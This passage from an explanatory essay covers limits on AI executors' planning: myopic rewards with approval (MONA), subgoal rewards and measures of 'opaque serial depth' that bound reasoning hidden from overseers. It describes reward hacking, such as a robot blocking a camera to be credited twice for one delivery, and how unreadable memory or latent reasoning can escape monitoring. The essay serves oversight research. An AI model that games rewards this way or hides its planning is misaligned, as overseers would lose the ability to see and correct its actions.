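Scoring pushes by distance gives the robot the least reason to plan, but the planner must then choose almost every push around the shelf.

Approval lets the planner send longer subgoals, but someone or something has to judge every push. The robot also won't be rewarded for a clever route if the overseer can't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA would rarely, if ever, find a move like "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played and experts first took for a mistake. Because of this drawback, they judged in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time, and intended it for much more capable ones.

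If the robot is rewarded for each subgoal and its value estimates stop at the end of that subgoal, it has no incentive to sacrifice one subgoal for a later one. It can still benefit from looking ahead within a subgoal. "Push the crate past the end of the shelf" requires little foresight, but "push the crate to the doorway" rewards planning the whole detour. The robot also has no incentive to leave the crate where the next subgoal will be easy. This restriction can reduce performance, as FeUdal Networks and Director both performed better when their executors also received the task reward.

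Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise in which rewards from a fixed number of future steps count in full and approval covers what comes after. In a harder version of the camera task, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the more future steps could count without the agent learning the hack. But engineers won't usually know how many steps an unwanted strategy takes, so they would have to choose a cautious limit.

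Rewarding the whole job gives the robot the most room to scheme for undeserved reward. For example, if a camera at the doorway counts deliveries, the robot could learn to leave a crate where it obstructs the camera's view and then get credit for the same delivery twice. A reward that ends at each subgoal removes the incentive to set up such a scheme during one subgoal and benefit from it during another. It doesn't prevent a scheme that fits within one subgoal, so the subgoals should be small enough for an overseer to judge accurately.

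## Does limiting a network's computation prevent planning?

An executor can plan only as far as its network's computation allows, whatever its rewards favour. Engineers could prevent long internal searches by giving it few layers and no memory, so that it must choose each action before such a search could finish. This limit still allows short look-ahead and the use of stored plans, and it makes executors much worse at some tasks.

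### Steps that depend on earlier steps

A search can examine many routes at once, but each step along a route depends on the steps before it. The warehouse robot can't work out where its fourth push would leave the crate until it has worked out where the third would. Each layer of a network uses the results of the layer before, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the network can take before it produces an output.

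When moves always work, a network could plan long trips in a few rounds of computation. In a building with 1,000 positions, it could find every pair of positions one move apart, join those moves into trips of two, then join those into trips of four. Ten rounds of joining would cover trips of up to 1,024 moves. But the network has to consider every pair of positions at once, which soon becomes impractical as the number of positions grows. A robot and four crates on 100 squares have about 376 million possible arrangements, so a table of all pairs of arrangements would have more than 10¹⁷ entries.

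Random outcomes make the shortcut harder to use, because there is no single route to join. The best move depends on the value of every place it might lead to, and those values depend on the best moves from there. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that finding the best policy is "P-complete", even when the agent knows the probability of every outcome. This means that, of the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time, it is among the hardest to speed up with parallel computation. When outcomes are certain, parallel computation can solve the same problems very fast.

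The result relies on a widely believed conjecture, P ≠ NC, which says that some of these problems can't be solved dramatically faster by adding processors. If the conjecture is true, a network with few layers can't find the best policy for every large problem of this kind. The result is about exact solutions as problems grow, so it doesn't give the number of layers needed for a particular warehouse.

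Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also considered agents that see only part of the state, as most robots do. Such agents most likely can't choose optimal actions efficiently in general, even after unlimited computation beforehand. Training is computation done beforehand, so planning stored during training has limits too. But an executor may not need to act optimally.

### Tasks that a small network can handle

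Some tasks need little search however many objects they involve. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) analyses how large a goal-conditioned policy must be for different tasks. In one example, block A sits on block B and the goal is to uncover B. The agent uncovers A, empties its hand while keeping A uncovered, and lifts A off. It never has to preserve more than one earlier result at a time.

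Mao and colleagues define a problem's width, k, as the number of results to protect. If N is the number of facts that could be true, such as "A is on B", a search backward from the goal takes roughly Nᵏ⁺¹ steps. With 100 facts, the search takes roughly 10,000 steps for a width of 1 and 100 million for a width of 3.

In the blocks task, the width stays the same however many blocks there are. One policy can therefore work for any number of blocks, though it may need more layers as the number grows. If there is a simple rule for choosing what to do next, a fixed number of layers may be enough. But Mao and colleagues think no network of fixed size is likely to solve Sokoban in general. The DRC agent doesn't contradict this, because nearly all its levels were small.

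A shallow executor might therefore stack crates reliably without planning, but fail when it has to push them through crowded rooms.

### Counting operations

Counting layers is a crude way to compare networks, because one kind of layer can do more than another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count simple operations instead. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or transforms a single number. The depth of a computation is the number of operations in its longest chain, where each operation needs the result of the one before.

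Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of sequential computing steps between points that people can read. In a language model, these points are usually the tokens it reads and writes. Everything it does between one token and the next counts as opaque.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

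- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies four numbers by weights in parallel, adds them in two rounds of pairs and applies the ReLU, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them in two rounds, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. By the same rules, HIRO's executor, whose two hidden layers are much larger, has a depth of about 30 if it receives at most 64 numbers as input. That depth is enough to compare a few options, but hardly enough to predict a long series of pushes.

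Language models are far deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text raises the bound by only eight operations.

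An upper bound this large can't rule out a short plan. Suppose that predicting and scoring one push takes 500 sequential operations. A depth of 4,490 would then be enough to look eight pushes ahead, and the network could examine many routes in parallel. The bound doesn't show that Gemma plans this way, and much of the network's depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers.

Limiting depth can't rule out stored planning either. A large enough lookup table can reproduce any network's answers at low depth, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit the size of the circuits they consider.

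### What memory adds

The design of a network can matter more than its number of layers. The table compares four designs, where L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens or time steps, and D is the number of activations at each. The last column leaves out the logarithms and assumes L = 50 and T = 1,000.

| Design | Opaque depth grows with | Layers or steps in a row |
|---|---|---:|
| Standard transformer | L(log T + log D) | 50 |
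| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 1,050 |
| Hidden chain of thought | L × T(log T + log D) | 50,000 |
| Persistent unreadable memory | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

A standard transformer can pass information from its last layer back to its first only by writing a token. A recurrent network also carries activations from one step to the next, so its longest chain of unreadable computation grows with each step. A model with a hidden chain of thought feeds its final activations back in as input instead of writing words. Persistent memory can carry unreadable results from one task to another, and the model can keep building on them.

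The DRC agent has a depth of only nine updates per move. But it keeps its memory between moves, so over a level of 120 steps, one opaque chain of computation can pass through 1,080 updates. Watching the agent's moves doesn't break this chain, because the memory carries information between steps without passing it through the moves. An executor without memory has to start again from its observations at every step.

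How the planner passes subgoals to the executor also matters. If the subgoals are in ordinary language, people can read what passes between the two networks. In FeUdal Networks, the planner instead sends a list of numbers from a learned internal space, so an unreadable chain of computation can run through both networks.

### Depth across current models

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a version of the measure with stricter rules about what counts as readable. A model's output counts only if the model first learned to use it for material humans can understand, and if developers haven't since added outputs with invented meanings or repurposed the old ones. Developers can apply these rules before training a model. The drawback is that written reasoning still counts as readable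 even if later training makes it garbled.

Their rules also allow each operation to do more. They get a bound of 1,954 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same network, so numbers from the two measures aren't comparable. For a standard transformer, the new measure is roughly:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here d is the number of activations per token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 activations per token and a text of about a million tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. Doubling the activations adds only 240, while doubling the layers doubles the depth.

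Depth has grown slowly in models with published weights. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters raised to the power of 0.26, so a model that uses 16 times as many parameters per token is only about twice as deep. If past trends in training continue, depth will double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in writing has a depth above 17,000.

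Two recent models measure as unusually deep for their number of layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does so because it contains long chains of operations that repeatedly rescale small sets of 16 numbers. These chains have no learned weights and couldn't hold a plan, so Sheffield and colleagues consider the model's high result a flaw in their depth measure. Kimi-K3 is deep because part of it works more like a recurrent network, which they find somewhat concerning.

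Other designs would raise depth far more. A model that took 1,000 reasoning steps by feeding its activations back to its first layer would be 1,000 times as deep as one pass through the network. Reasoning in invented tokens or feeding blends of several words back into the model would have the same effect. Agents that exchanged activations could also form a very long opaque chain of computation.

Looped transformers are a less extreme case. They run the same layers several times before producing each token, so two passes through 60 layers count about the same as one pass through 120. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that can repeat its block of layers any number of times when in use. If an executor had this design, whoever ran it could raise the limit on its computation without retraining it.

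### How far models plan without writing

A network's depth limits how much planning it can do internally. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how much of that capacity models use by giving them route-finding problems without letting them write any reasoning. In a warehouse version of the problem, several corridors lead away from a junction, each with the same number of rooms in a row, and the charger is in the last room of one corridor. The model gets a shuffled list of which rooms connect and has to name the first room on the way to the charger. The connections near the junction don't show which corridor is correct, so the model has to trace the connections between the junction and the charger.

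A small transformer trained from scratch learned to solve problems of up to three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training on the task. GPT-5.4 reached seven after seeing examples in its prompt, but only in the sense that it did detectably better than chance. When Xu and colleagues let models write out their reasoning, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

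The limit seems to come mainly from training. Models trained only on problems of six or more steps never learned to solve them, but models trained on shorter problems could solve problems of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to handle at least 15 steps because their training mixed short and long problems. An executor may get a similar mixture by default. Hindsight relabelling, for example, can turn one long attempt into practice at reaching goals at many distances. GPT-5.4's seven-step limit is therefore not a good reason to expect the same limit in an executor.

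GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, does better on related tests. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), it is a looped transformer, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited how much it uses this design. OpenAI's chief scientist said its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani asked GPT-6 Astra questions that require several facts in a row and had it answer without any written reasoning. To answer one question, a model had to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra got this right every time, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol got it right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube instead of naming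 it, Astra scored 70% and Sol zero. Subramani estimates the limit at roughly four to five such steps for Astra and two to three for Sol.

The test was informal and used 24 prompts, and recalling facts in sequence differs from choosing among possible actions. Still, the result suggests that a modest change in depth can accompany a large change in hidden reasoning. Subramani's tentative explanation is that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. If so, two executors of equal depth could differ considerably in how far ahead they plan.

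*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* covers more kinds of task, again without written reasoning. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups perfectly. It solved 78% of chess puzzles and 70% of Tower of London problems, but only 31% of sudokus. The Tower of London is a standard test of planning in which one rearranges balls on pegs. Leela also solves many chess puzzles in a single pass, which makes Astra's chess score less surprising.

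The post also estimates that Astra's success rate falls to 50% at a task length of between 8 minutes and an hour for people. That range is weak evidence because it depends on the assumption that Astra would score zero on ten longer benchmarks that don't exist. Without those benchmarks, the estimate is two and a half hours. Commenters on the post objected to the assumption.

Adding meaningless text can also help a model solve problems. When the researchers put the numbers from 1 to 500 after each problem, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 89%. Extra input lets a transformer do more computation in parallel but barely lengthens its longest chain of operations. A limit on depth therefore doesn't determine how much an executor can work out before it acts.

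### The cost of a shallow executor

Keeping an executor shallow can make it much less useful. Wang and colleagues compared 4-layer goal-reaching agents with agents of up to 64 layers, measuring how long each stayed near its goal. The deeper agents did two to five times as well in robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times as well in long mazes and more than 50 times as well in simulated-humanoid tasks. Widening the networks helped less than deepening them. With the humanoid, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 2,048.

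These gains may come from better control of the humanoid's body rather than from planning, because that control is difficult even when there is no route to find. A limit on computation meant to prevent planning could therefore also make an executor clumsy.

In those comparisons, Wang and colleagues deepened both the policy and the value network that trained it. When they varied the two separately, the policy's depth mattered more in an ant maze, and the value network's depth mattered more in a task where an arm pushed an object. Only the policy runs when the executor acts, so for some tasks engineers might train a shallow executor with a deep value network and keep much of the benefit of depth as stored planning.

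For a language-model executor, the equivalent restriction is to stop it from writing out its reasoning. Kurtulush tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) by limiting most answers from three models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to 32 or 64 tokens. Accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems was 54 to 68 percentage points lower than with written reasoning, and it fell further on problems that needed more steps. The difference was less than 5 points on multiple-choice questions that depend mostly on knowledge. An executor that only has to match a step to a familiar tool might therefore lose little accuracy, but one that has to combine several results could become nearly useless.

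Kurtulush also considered a theorem which proves that transformers without written reasoning must fail at certain long calculations. For these models, the theorem guarantees failure only on prompts of more than 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. It supports the general idea of a limit, but it doesn't show that a real executor is unable to plan.

Letting the executor write its reasoning recovers most of the lost performance, but it also removes the limit on planning. Each written step becomes input for the next pass, so the plan can be as long as the text. Opaque serial depth stays the same because readable text separates the passes. An overseer can read a long plan and stop it, provided the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. But a plan that fits within one pass may never appear in the text. The crate's route around the shelf takes only five pushes, so a current language model might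 be able to plan it without writing anything down.
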